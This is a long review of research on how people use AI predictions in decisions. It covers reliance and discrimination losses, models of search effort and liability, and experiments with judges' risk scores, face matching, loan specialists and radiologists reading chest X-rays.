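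The doctor follows the AI on 40 sharp scans and 20 blurred ones, and gets 64 right. Someone who also followed it 60 times, but on the 60 scans where doing so helps most, would get 76 right. The doctor therefore loses 4 right answers by following the AI too often (the "reliance loss") and 12 by following it in the wrong cases (the "discrimination loss"). These losses are 20 and 60 percent of the possible gain of 20 right answers.

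Guo and colleagues applied the measure to an earlier experiment with questions from the American law school admission test. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this barely reduced their performance. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling people to trust the AI less would hardly have helped. In another experiment, about fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even a person who chose perfectly when to follow it would barely have beaten the AI alone. This made synergy, where a person with AI does better than either alone, almost impossible.

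The calculation may overstate the discrimination loss when every case is unique, because it then gives the ideal chooser some hindsight about the answers the chooser is supposed to predict. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and reached the same conclusions. The ideal chooser also has to pick one of the two answers it is given. This matters little when the answers are yes or no, but someone combining independent estimates of 60 and 80 percent should answer 86 percent, which neither source offered.

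A measure can be used to test an explanation for poor results. For example, if someone blames excessive trust but the reliance loss is close to zero, that explanation is wrong.

### When a better AI makes people look less hard

The calculations so far assume that the person has already gathered their evidence, wants only to make the right decision and knows what the AI's number refers to. Economists and computer scientists have built models in which one of these assumptions fails.

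*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a worker who has to search for evidence rather than starting with it. The worker decides how hard to look for the best option by weighing the expected gain against the effort. The AI finds the organisation's preferred option with a known probability and otherwise offers nothing. As the AI succeeds more often, the worker gains less from searching and so searches less.

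Suppose a worker without AI finds the right answer 80 percent of the time, and would be equally happy if the AI found it. If the cost of effort rises with its square, the worker's success rate falls in proportion to how often the AI succeeds. With an AI that succeeds half the time, the worker's rate halves to 40 percent. The AI finds the answer in half of the remaining 60 percent of cases, so together they succeed 70 percent of the time, less often than the worker did alone. An AI that succeeds 90 percent of the time raises the total to 91 percent, although the worker makes very little effort.

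The worker searches hardest when they have the final say and dislike what the AI would choose. An organisation might therefore do better with a less reliable AI than it could afford, or even with one biased towards options that its staff dislike, because staff would then search harder to avoid them. This does not hold if the worker's effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality, and a perfect AI is always worth having.

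The paper is purely theoretical, and its basic model leaves out the common danger of an AI confidently giving a wrong answer. In this model, the harm comes entirely from evidence that nobody gathers. But the idea fits Todd and Benbasat's finding that people used computer tools to save effort rather than to consider more information.

The model predicts that workers with a very good AI will open fewer records and ask fewer questions than workers with a poor one, so finding no difference would count against it. Showing harm would also require evidence that they find fewer answers in the cases the AI cannot solve, because some of the searching they skipped may have been redundant.

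### When departing from the advice is costly

A doctor might believe that the AI is wrong and still follow it, for fear of what will happen if the AI turns out to be right. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this by adding a personal penalty for mistakes that a person makes by going against the recommendation, but not for mistakes made by following it.

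Suppose a needless follow-up scan counts as a loss of 1 unit and a missed brain bleed as a loss of 9. The doctor should order the scan if the chance of a bleed is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. Now suppose the AI recommends the scan, and missing a bleed after overruling it would add another 9 units to the doctor's loss. The threshold falls to 1/(1 + 9 + 9), or about 5 percent. If a patient's risk is 7 percent after fully accounting for the AI's recommendation, the doctor now orders a scan they would otherwise have thought unnecessary.

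The extra penalty for a miss could come from audits, lawsuits or public criticism, or it could be psychological. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, people weigh losses from a reference point more heavily than gains. If the recommendation sets the reference point and losses count double, the penalty for a miss doubles, as in the example.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this extra penalty for mistakes makes people follow recommendations more often and can make their decisions worse than they would be with no recommendation. Without the penalty, a recommendation that people interpret correctly cannot make decisions worse on average. The penalty distorts decisions most in uncertain cases, because people who are sure of the answer don't expect to make a mistake. Having the AI give no recommendation in borderline cases can therefore improve decisions,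 even though it withholds information.

The model's central assumption seems plausible for medicine. Bettelheim (2026) reported in the Axios article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that mock jurors judge doctors more harshly for missing a problem if an AI had flagged it. Michael Bernstein and colleagues published the research in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In the brain-bleed case, 72.9 percent sided with the patient when the AI had detected the bleed, compared with just over 56 percent when AI wasn't mentioned and half when the AI had missed the bleed too.

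That is about 1.3 times the rate without AI, a smaller increase than the doubling in the example. If losing a lawsuit were the doctor's only concern about a miss, the threshold in the example would fall from 10 percent to about 8 percent.

Part of the extra blame may also be justified, because an AI's warning is evidence and a careful doctor should look again after receiving one. Jurors were more lenient when they learned how often the AI made mistakes, which suggests that they had been overestimating it. Blame also seems to depend on how the doctor used the AI. In the follow-up study *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the radiologist read the scan either once, with the AI's warning visible, or twice, first without the AI and then with it. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75 percent of jurors blamed the radiologist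 after a single reading, compared with 53 percent after two.

People also judge a doctor by standards other than an AI's recommendation. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended an American experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor followed or rejected an AI's advice on chemotherapy dose. They then rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings from 1,202 American adults.

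| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended that dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

A doctor's rating was about 0.4 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose they gave, whether or not that dose was standard. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by about 0.3 points, whatever the AI had recommended. A doctor who rejected a standard recommendation therefore lost both gains. A doctor who rejected a nonstandard one lost the gain from agreeing with the AI but got the gain from following normal practice, so their rating was about the same as if they had accepted it. The 248 German doctors in the study also rated rejecting standard advice as less reasonable than accepting it, and saw no meaningful difference when the advice was nonstandard. McLaughlin and Spiess's extra penalty therefore needs a second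 reference point, normal practice, whose effect can cancel out that of the first.

These studies show what jurors and medical experts might do after a patient comes to harm, but not whether doctors foresee this and change their decisions. It would count against the model if a recommendation affected doctors' decisions only by changing their estimate of the risk. Researchers could test this by asking doctors for their estimate as well as their decision. If doctors with the same estimate order the same scans whether or not they would have to overrule an AI, then having to overrule it does not appear to affect their decisions.

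### When people misunderstand what the model learned from

Even a careful person who wants only the best outcome can misread an accurate prediction if they don't know what treatment the patients in the training data received. Suppose an AI predicts that a cancer patient will live for two months. Aggressive treatment might help a great deal if the AI learned from patients who had hardly any treatment, but comfort care is probably better if those patients had the most aggressive treatment available.

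*2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) simulates a doctor who reasons perfectly from such predictions. The doctor first uses the prediction to update their beliefs about past patients and about how well the treatment works, then uses those beliefs to choose a treatment for the new patient.

A simplified version of one of their simulations shows how this can go wrong. An average patient would live 4 months without chemotherapy, and each unit of the drug adds 1 month. Past patients received 12 units on average, so the model correctly predicts 16 months of survival. The doctor must choose between 10 and 20 units, and gives the higher dose only if they expect it to add more than 5 months. Without the AI, a doctor who knows the drug's true effect expects 10 extra months and correctly chooses the higher dose.

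Suppose this doctor is wrongly certain that past patients received 30 units. They would expect those patients to live 34 months. When they see a prediction of 16, they conclude that 30 units added only 12 months, or 0.4 months per unit. The higher dose now seems to add only 4 months, so they choose the lower one, and the patient loses 10 months of life. In the simulations, the doctor is less certain and somewhat revises their beliefs about both the past dose and the effect of each unit, but a sufficiently wrong belief about past treatment still leads to worse outcomes than having no AI.

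The same reasoning can correct a mistake. If the doctor knows that past patients received 12 units but thinks each unit adds only 0.2 months, they expect a prediction of 6.4 months. When the AI predicts 16 months instead, they learn the drug's true effect. Whether the AI helps or harms can depend on which of the doctor's beliefs is wrong.

Telling doctors how the patients in the data were treated helps with this problem. Making the AI more accurate at predicting what happened under past treatment does not solve it, and neither does making the doctor more rational. The same problem could arise in child protection if past visits prevented harm. A low score might then mean that similar families were safe because someone visited them, so a visit could still be necessary.

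The simulations use simple linear relationships, artificial data and a single prediction, so they show that the harm is possible but not that it is common. Real doctors may not draw such elaborate conclusions from one number. Researchers could test this by giving doctors the same prediction with different descriptions of how past patients were treated. If the descriptions changed neither the doctors' estimates of the treatment's effect nor their choice of treatment, that would be evidence against the model as a description of how doctors use predictions.

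## Laboratory experiments on how advice shifts the weight people give to cues

A judge who sees a risk score might detain more defendants because the score raised the judge's estimate of the danger, or because it led the judge to give danger more weight relative to the defendant's liberty. Earlier experiments had found that scores changed the simulated sentences of law students and judges, but they could not separate these two effects. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) designed an experiment that could separate them.

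### How much risk counts in the decision

One study recruited 2,140 Americans online. About half read about defendants awaiting trial, and the rest read about people applying for government loans to improve their homes. Both decisions involve more than risk, because detention deprives defendants of their liberty and the loans are meant to help people on low incomes. Some participants also saw the predicted risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial, or that the applicant would not repay. The prediction was a percentage and came without a recommendation.

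About three quarters of the participants made decisions, and the others only estimated risk. Nobody did both, because asking for an estimate would have drawn attention to risk even among people who saw no score. Green and Chen used the estimators' average for each case as a stand-in for what the deciders believed, with separate averages for people with and without the score. This let them compare decisions at the same perceived risk. If a score only improves estimates, participants should detain a defendant with a perceived risk of 30 percent equally often with and without it.

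| | Pretrial, no score | Pretrial, with score | Loans, no score | Loans, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the risk | 40.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Quality of the estimates (1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Defendants detained or loans rejected | 44.5% | 42.1% | 22.1% | 23.1% |

The estimates improved in both tasks, but the score also changed what people decided at a given perceived risk. In the loan task, people who saw the score thought the loans were much safer, yet rejected about as many. At a perceived risk of 30 percent, the chance of rejection was 8.7 percent without the score and 18.8 percent with it. In the pretrial task, the score made the chance of detention rise more steeply with perceived risk. It lowered that chance by 6.3 percentage points at a perceived risk of 30 percent and raised it by 8.7 points at 60 percent.

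To work out the consequences, Green and Chen simulated a score that improved people's estimates but did not change how much risk counted. Compared with that simulation, the actual change in behaviour widened the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants by 1.9 percentage points, from 5.6 to 7.5. In the pretrial simulation, the change reduced detention for both groups, but more for white defendants. The change in behaviour also raised loan rejections by 8.3 points, from 14.9 to 23.2 percent. Most of that increase therefore consists of extra loans that better estimates should have led people to approve but did not.

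People did not seem to notice the change in themselves. Afterwards, those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

The experiment is strong evidence that better estimates need not lead to matching decisions, but weaker evidence about why. Green and Chen paid a bonus for accuracy to the estimators but not to the deciders, who may have taken less notice of the score. If so, the deciders still thought the loans were risky, and their apparent extra caution was partly neglect of the score.

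The steeper pretrial response could also arise because the score makes people's risk estimates more alike. Suppose everyone detains defendants whose risk they put above 50 percent. If people's estimates for one defendant average 60 percent but vary widely, many people will release that defendant. If a score brings the estimates close to 60 percent, nearly everyone will detain, although nobody gives risk more weight than before. Green and Chen say their data rule out a related explanation, that the score merely made people more confident in their estimates.

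The researchers also caution that judges and loan officers have specialised knowledge and a professional identity that online participants lack. They still expect some of the behaviour to carry over, because judges and financial professionals are prone to many of the same biases as lay people, and earlier lay experiments produced patterns similar to those in real courts. They do not know why the score had different effects in the two tasks. One possibility they raise is that people already think about risk when deciding on detention, so the score strengthened an existing concern, whereas in lending it introduced a new one.

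### Taking on a model's weights

The score also changed which facts influenced people's estimates. In the pretrial task, it led people to consider the defendant's age and to give less weight to violent charges and past failures to appear. In the loan task, it led people to give more weight to income and the interest rate and to consider the length of the loan.

This can happen without anyone paying more attention to a defendant's age. Suppose a person ignores age, and the score is 10 points lower for a 45-year-old than for an otherwise identical 25-year-old. If the person moves 40 percent of the way from their own estimate to the score, their final estimates for the two will differ by 4 points, and a researcher will find that they give weight to age. People can adopt part of a model's cue weights this way without knowing what the weights are. Taking the score away would help to distinguish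 moving toward the score from learning to use age, because someone who had learned to use age would keep using it.

Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, model advice explicitly as a change in cue weights. They asked 202 people, also recruited online, to judge whether patients had diabetes from six facts, including age, body mass index and blood glucose. One group worked alone. The other groups each had a different form of help from an AI that was right 87 percent of the time:

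- **Immediate advice:** people saw the AI's answer and its confidence along with the patient's details.
- **Delayed advice:** people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's.
- **Explanation only:** people never saw the AI's answer, but the screen highlighted the two facts that had influenced it most.

In the model, a person multiplies each fact, scaled from 0 to 1, by a weight, and answers "diabetes" if the total is above zero. Immediate advice changes the weights for that patient:

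new weight = old weight ± AI's confidence × the person's shift for that fact

The sign is plus if the AI answers "diabetes" and minus if it answers "no diabetes". Suppose someone gives blood glucose a weight of 1 and mistakenly gives age a weight of −2. A patient with 0.8 for glucose and 0.5 for age gets a total of −0.2, so the person answers no. If the AI answers "diabetes" with a confidence of 0.9 and the person's shift is 0.5 for both facts, each weight rises by 0.45, to 1.45 and −1.55. The total rises to about 0.39, and the person switches to yes.

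For delayed advice, the model uses one shift when the AI agrees with the person's first answer and another when it disagrees. For explanations, it increases the highlighted facts' share of the final judgement and reduces the share of the other facts.

Li and colleagues fitted the model to half of each person's answers and used it to predict the rest. It predicted 80.0 percent correctly for immediate advice and 82.5 percent for delayed advice, compared with 76.8 and 81.2 percent for the best standard method they tried. For explanations, it predicted 71.5 percent correctly, slightly less than the 72.8 percent for ordinary logistic regression, though it did better on another measure of fit.

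These results don't establish that people reweighed the facts. The model started with information about how people in general judge these patients, whereas the standard methods had to learn each person's habits from about 15 answers. The model's shifts for any one person must also all have the same sign, so a trusted "diabetes" recommendation makes every fact count more towards diabetes. That is hard to distinguish from leaning towards the AI's answer. The explanation group is the clearest test of reweighing because it had no answer to lean towards, and the model had no clear advantage in that group.

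### Anchoring, or reasonable trust?

Anchoring means keeping an estimate too close to a number seen beforehand. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, recounts the classic demonstration by Tversky and Kahneman, who spun a wheel of fortune before asking people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 estimated 25 percent, and people who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45 percent. The number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question, so any influence it had was a mistake.

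*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to AI. In its version of Bayes' rule, anchoring means raising the AI's likelihood ratio to a power above 1, the opposite of automation neglect. The researchers asked people to predict whether students would pass a class and told them that the AI was 85 percent accurate. They chose practice questions on which the AI was that accurate, but it was much less accurate afterwards.

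Their larger experiment had 479 participants, who could see three useful facts that the AI lacked, such as how long the student studied. People working alone were right 61.9 percent of the time, the AI 60 percent, and people with the AI between 61 and 61.9 percent. Although these totals were similar, the advice greatly changed which questions people got right. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, people working alone were right 61.8 percent of the time, while those who had its advice and a fixed time for each question were right only 36.4 percent.

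Rastogi and colleagues attribute the drop to anchoring bias. Collins objects that people were acting sensibly on what the researchers had told them. Bayes' rule supports this. Suppose that passes and fails are equally common, and that a person who is right 62 percent of the time disagrees with an AI whose errors are independent of theirs. If the AI is right 85 percent of the time, its answer has a 78 percent chance of being correct, so the person should switch. If it is right only 60 percent of the time, the chance is 48 percent, so the person should not switch. The advice did harm when the AI was wrong, but mostly because people were mistaken about its accuracy.

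In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people comparing photographs of faces followed the AI more often when the researchers described it as more accurate, although its real accuracy was the same.

The stated accuracy may not explain all of Rastogi and colleagues' results. In a smaller experiment, they gave 47 people between 10 and 25 seconds per question and reversed some of the AI's correct predictions. People rejected 48 percent of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25, although they had been told the same thing about the AI's accuracy. This suggests that some of the agreement came from a lack of time to think, but with so few people the estimate is imprecise, and the effect could be close to zero.

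Telling people when to doubt the AI also helped. In the larger experiment, among people who had extra time for the low-confidence questions, those who saw these questions labelled as low-confidence got 43.8 percent right when the AI was wrong, compared with 37.5 percent for those who saw no label.

### Aversion and appreciation

Collins argues that people more often follow good statistical advice too little than too much. The best-known evidence comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In its first study, 361 people predicted business students' performance from eight facts in each student's application. Some participants first worked through 15 practice cases and saw how accurate their own forecasts, a statistical model's forecasts, or both had been. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

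In five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen a forecasting model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake, and they named this pattern "algorithm aversion". Arkes, Dawes and Christensen had earlier found a similar pattern, in which people abandoned a good rule to try to avoid its visible errors.

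Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and pointed out that people already use algorithms to choose films, partners and investments. This finding and that of Dietvorst and colleagues can both be true, because Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be willing to trust an algorithm until they saw it make mistakes. Their participants also had to use the model for all ten forecasts or for none, whereas someone who can revise an estimate can follow advice partway.

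In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a 2018 follow-up by the same three researchers, people were more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts. Collins reanalysed the data for people who chose the model. Those who could adjust each forecast by a limited amount did about as well as the unadjusted model, while those who could change ten of the forecasts made them worse. Even people who choose to use an algorithm may therefore give it too little weight.

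Matej Hrkalovic (2026) describes the evidence on AI advice about choosing people to work with as limited and mixed. Some studies find that people distrust AI on social matters such as dating, while others find that they value it more than human help.

Other recent experiments test whether people can tell good advice from bad, which matters more for accuracy than whether they like algorithms. In *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (2025), harder comparisons made people less accurate and less able to recognise when the AI was wrong, so people may be worst at judging advice on the hard comparisons where they most need it.

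A favourable attitude to AI can make this worse. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people to tell real faces from AI-generated ones, with guidance that was right only half the time and so deserved no weight. When the researchers labelled the guidance as coming from an AI, people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling the faces apart. Attitudes to AI made no such difference when the researchers labelled it as coming from humans.

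### When the advice arrives

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether showing people an AI's answer later helps, since seeing it too early might stop them from thinking. The AI judged whether two photographs showed the same person and was correct 92.5 percent of the time.

In one experiment, 80 people sometimes saw the AI's answer from the start and sometimes had to ask for it. When they had to ask, they did so in only 27 percent of cases, and their overall accuracy was about the same either way. Having to ask led to slightly more errors when the AI was right, because people often missed good advice. It seemed to reduce errors when the AI was wrong, but there were too few of these cases to be sure. When people did ask, they tended to follow the answer, probably because they asked when they were unsure.

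In another experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. They then kept a wrong answer 41 percent of the time when the AI was right, and a right answer 84 percent of the time when the AI was wrong. Their final accuracy was 93.2 percent, not significantly different from their accuracy when the advice was on screen from the start.

Kokje and colleagues conclude that giving advice later makes people rely less on wrong answers, but also less on right ones. Their second set-up, which showed only disagreements, had nearly the opposite result when all cases are counted. People ended up rejecting a correct AI answer in 4.0 percent of cases, compared with 5.6 percent when they saw the advice immediately, but they ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 2.8 percent of cases, compared with 2.1 percent. In most of those 2.8 percent, the person and the AI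 had made the same mistake, so nothing on the screen prompted a second look. Showing only disagreements therefore works poorly when people and the AI tend to make the same errors.

In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, Cooper, Lim and colleagues (2025) also found no effect of the timing of advice on how well people spotted deepfakes overall, although the advice itself helped. So far, delaying advice seems to change which mistakes people make more than it changes the number of mistakes.

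### How much evidence is enough

Signal detection theory can be used to measure such changes. It separates a person's ability to distinguish two kinds of case from the amount of evidence they require before answering "yes". Suppose one investigator identifies 69 percent of guilty suspects and wrongly accuses 31 percent of innocent ones, while another identifies 84 percent and wrongly accuses 50 percent. By this measure, the two have the same ability, and if half the suspects are guilty, their accuracy is nearly the same, at 69 and 67 percent. But the second investigator requires less evidence, and so accuses many more innocent people.

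In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used the theory to compare ways of presenting an AI's help. They asked 290 people to decide whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, some with help from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs. However, people who saw a recommendation required less evidence than people without AI to answer that the theme was present, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation required about as much evidence as people without AI. They took 48.5 seconds per case, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

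People who knew more about this kind of puzzle were better at it, but their thresholds were no different from other people's. Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a "hidden bias". Whether it is harmful depends on how serious each of the two errors is and on people's initial thresholds. Participants without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so a lower threshold may have corrected some of this excess caution. In a criminal investigation, the same shift could lead to more false accusations.

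### What one session leaves out

These experiments lasted about an hour or less, and people's use of advice can change over years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examined hospital records from nearly 400 radiologists who used an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12 percent.

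The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have developed automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid even when other available information shows it is wrong. Improvements to the software's interface over the period might also have contributed. Even after years of use, some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots and others almost none. A single session with lay participants could have produced either the 30 percent or the 12 percent figure, depending on how much practice and feedback it included, but it would not have shown the change between them.

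Mistakes in these laboratory tasks also had no consequences beyond a lost bonus. Real consequences might make people check the AI more carefully, or follow it more closely for fear of blame, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. These experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

The tasks also gave participants nearly all the relevant facts on one screen, so participants had little outside knowledge that a score could lead them to ignore and little reason to search for more. These experiments can show how a score changes the weight people give to facts they already see, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it stops people from finding or using other facts.

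## Experiments with professionals who receive predictions

Professionals could be better than lay people at using an AI's predictions, because they have practised the judgement the AI is meant to help with and often know things about a case that the AI does not. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with radiologists, in an experiment that separated the value of the AI's prediction from the value of information only the doctor had. The figures here come from the latest revision of their paper, dated August 2026.

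### Chest X-rays with and without a prediction

The 227 radiologists mostly worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. They looked at chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's history, both or neither. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave the probability that it was present and said whether it needed follow-up.

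The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which can change what an image means. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely, and the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely. The AI had no access to the history because its developers had trained it only on X-rays.

Each radiologist worked both with and without the AI, because radiologists differ so much in skill that comparing separate groups would have required a very large sample. Most read different patients' cases in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 cases four times, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the AI's earlier answers, and 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it.

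Most of these findings have no definitive test, so accuracy here means agreement with five experienced chest specialists, who had both the X-ray and the patient's history. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a measure of how likely a patient with the condition is to receive a higher estimate than a patient without it. The best combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own estimate would have scored 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained useful information that the AI's predictions lacked, and most radiologists could have become much more accurate by combining the two.

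Seeing the AI's predictions reduced the distance between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18 percent, but on average it brought their estimates no closer to the specialists' verdict. They also took about 4 percent longer per patient. Seeing the patient's history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4 percent. Offering some of the radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

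### Why average accuracy did not rise

Gains in some cases roughly offset losses in others in the average. Radiologists who saw the AI's prediction were more accurate than those who did not when the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, but less accurate when it gave a middling probability.

Automation neglect alone cannot explain the losses. Someone who gives a good prediction too little weight still adjusts their judgement in the right direction, but not far enough, and Agarwal and colleagues prove that such a person never decides worse with the AI than without it. Correlation neglect can make people's decisions worse because it can shift their judgement in the wrong direction.

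Suppose 20 percent of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 40 percent chance, while the AI estimates 30 percent. If the AI has already used everything the radiologist saw, the radiologist should lower the estimate to 30 percent. But because 30 percent is above the usual 20, a radiologist who ignores the overlap would treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence of the disease and raise the estimate to 53 percent.

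The researchers' estimates show both errors. In the formula for combining odds, the radiologists raised the AI's likelihood ratio to a power of 0.26, which turns a ratio of 4 into about 1.4. They raised their own odds to a power of 0.88, close to the correct value of 1. With these weights, the radiologist in the example would end up at about 45 percent. Neglecting the AI's prediction makes the error smaller, but the radiologist still increases the estimate when it should decrease. The radiologists in the study also increased their estimates, on average, when the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 percent, whereas correct reasoning would have lowered them.

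Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by what ignoring the overlap would do to them.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in average error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no further than warranted | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Right direction, but further than warranted | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

The three changes almost cancel out when weighted by their shares. Sorting by the radiologists' unaided estimates is a weakness because someone who gives an extreme answer once tends to give a milder one next time, even without an AI. Sorting by the AI's confidence avoids this problem and still shows gains in some cases and losses in others.

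The radiologists may have weighed their own evidence almost correctly because of their expertise. Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, interviewed Alex Moehring, one of the experimenters, who had also given AI predictions to fact-checkers. The fact-checkers sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95 percent chance of being true. Their main mistake was overconfidence in their own information. Moehring suggests that radiologists learn how much to trust their own impressions by reading so many X-rays. They do not learn from this how much to trust an AI's prediction, although about 60 percent of those in the experiment had used AI tools for radiology before.

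Other research has found that radiologists follow AI too readily. Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance* reports on a mammography study in which automation bias impaired even very experienced readers. This is compatible with the finding of Agarwal and colleagues, who measured the weight radiologists give an AI across all cases. A radiologist who gives it too little weight overall can still follow it in particular cases where the image shows that it is wrong.

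### Less use of the patient's history

*Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, found that radiologists made less use of a patient's history when they saw an AI's predictions. The AI lacks this history, so if it reads the image well, the history should be the radiologist's most useful contribution. Without the AI, the history improved radiologists' judgements most in the cases where it was most informative, but when they had the AI, their judgements moved furthest from the benchmark in those same cases.

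A doctor who gets better information from the image needs the patient's history less, so it is reasonable for the history to lose some value. But the loss was about 2.6 times as large as this would justify. The radiologists worked as hard as before but engaged less with the history, and only the most skilled avoided the loss. In the model of Athey and colleagues, by contrast, a good AI reduces effort.

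Agarwal and colleagues found no significant difference in how much patients' histories helped on average with and without the AI. This does not contradict the working paper, because an average over all patients could miss a loss concentrated among those whose history matters most. However, it suggests that the loss is limited to some cases.

### Separate roles for doctor and AI

If doctors combine predictions with their own evidence badly, one response is to stop asking them to do it. Pranav Rajpurkar, another of the experimenters, and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed this in an editorial in the journal *Radiology*. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes their three ways of dividing the work:

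- **AI first:** the AI does the early work, such as preparing the patient's background from medical records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- **Doctor first:** the radiologist makes the diagnosis, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- **Dividing the cases:** the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

The X-ray experiment supports the third arrangement. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should diagnose cloudy areas in the lungs, given that a radiologist's reading costs about $10. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If the cost is high enough, radiologists should be involved in about half the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would usually be to show them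 the prediction in the cases they handled.

That calculation covers one finding at a time and assumes radiologists would read as they did in the experiment. A radiologist who knows that the AI has already handled the easy cases might read the rest differently. The experiment also provides no evidence for the AI-first arrangement, in which the AI would select the facts from the patient's record. If the AI left out something important, the radiologist could lose their main advantage over it.

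Dividing cases between doctors and AI also gives up the extra accuracy that could come from combining their evidence. Moehring would rather pursue that accuracy, either by training people to reason about probabilities or by building an AI that concentrates on what doctors tend to miss. The second idea is meant to reduce correlation neglect by reducing the overlap between the AI's evidence and the doctor's. The experiment provides no evidence that either remedy works, and Dreyfuss and Hoong cite earlier research in which training people out of such errors mostly failed unless it was very extensive. They also note that cases can't be divided where a person must make every final decision for legal or practical reasons.

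### Telling loan specialists less

Dreyfuss and Hoong's own solution is to simplify the prediction and leave every decision to the person. They asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors to approve applications they expected the borrower to repay on time and reject the rest, and paid a 10-cent bonus for each correct decision. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's estimate as a percentage. The other three learned only whether the estimate was above or below a cutoff, which was 30, 50 or 70 percent depending on the group.

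According to the theory behind the experiment, the best cutoff is the one at which someone with only the AI's estimate would switch from rejecting to approving. In this experiment, that cutoff was 50 percent, because wrong approvals and wrong rejections were equally bad. Specialists who saw only whether the estimate was above 50 percent were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the percentage itself, and 6 points more accurate than those with no AI. They also decided about 7 percent faster than those who saw the percentage.

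An example shows how less information could have led to better decisions. Suppose a specialist thinks an applicant has a 30 percent chance of repaying, and the AI estimates 55 percent. If the specialist moves 60 percent of the way towards the AI's estimate, they reach 45 percent and reject the loan, although the AI's estimate favours approval. Suppose instead they learn only that the estimate is above 50 percent, and that such loans have a 75 percent chance of repayment on average. If they again move 60 percent of the way, they reach 57 percent and approve the loan. Grouping borderline loans with clearly good ones raises the figure the specialist receives, which makes up for their reluctance to move all the way.

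The task suited this approach because the specialists had nothing to add to the AI's estimate and only needed to follow it more closely. Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory also covers people with useful knowledge of their own, but this experiment did not test that case. At the Colorado hotline, a simple "high risk" message might lead a social worker to dismiss a good reason to disagree, such as a new allegation that falls short of the legal definition of abuse.

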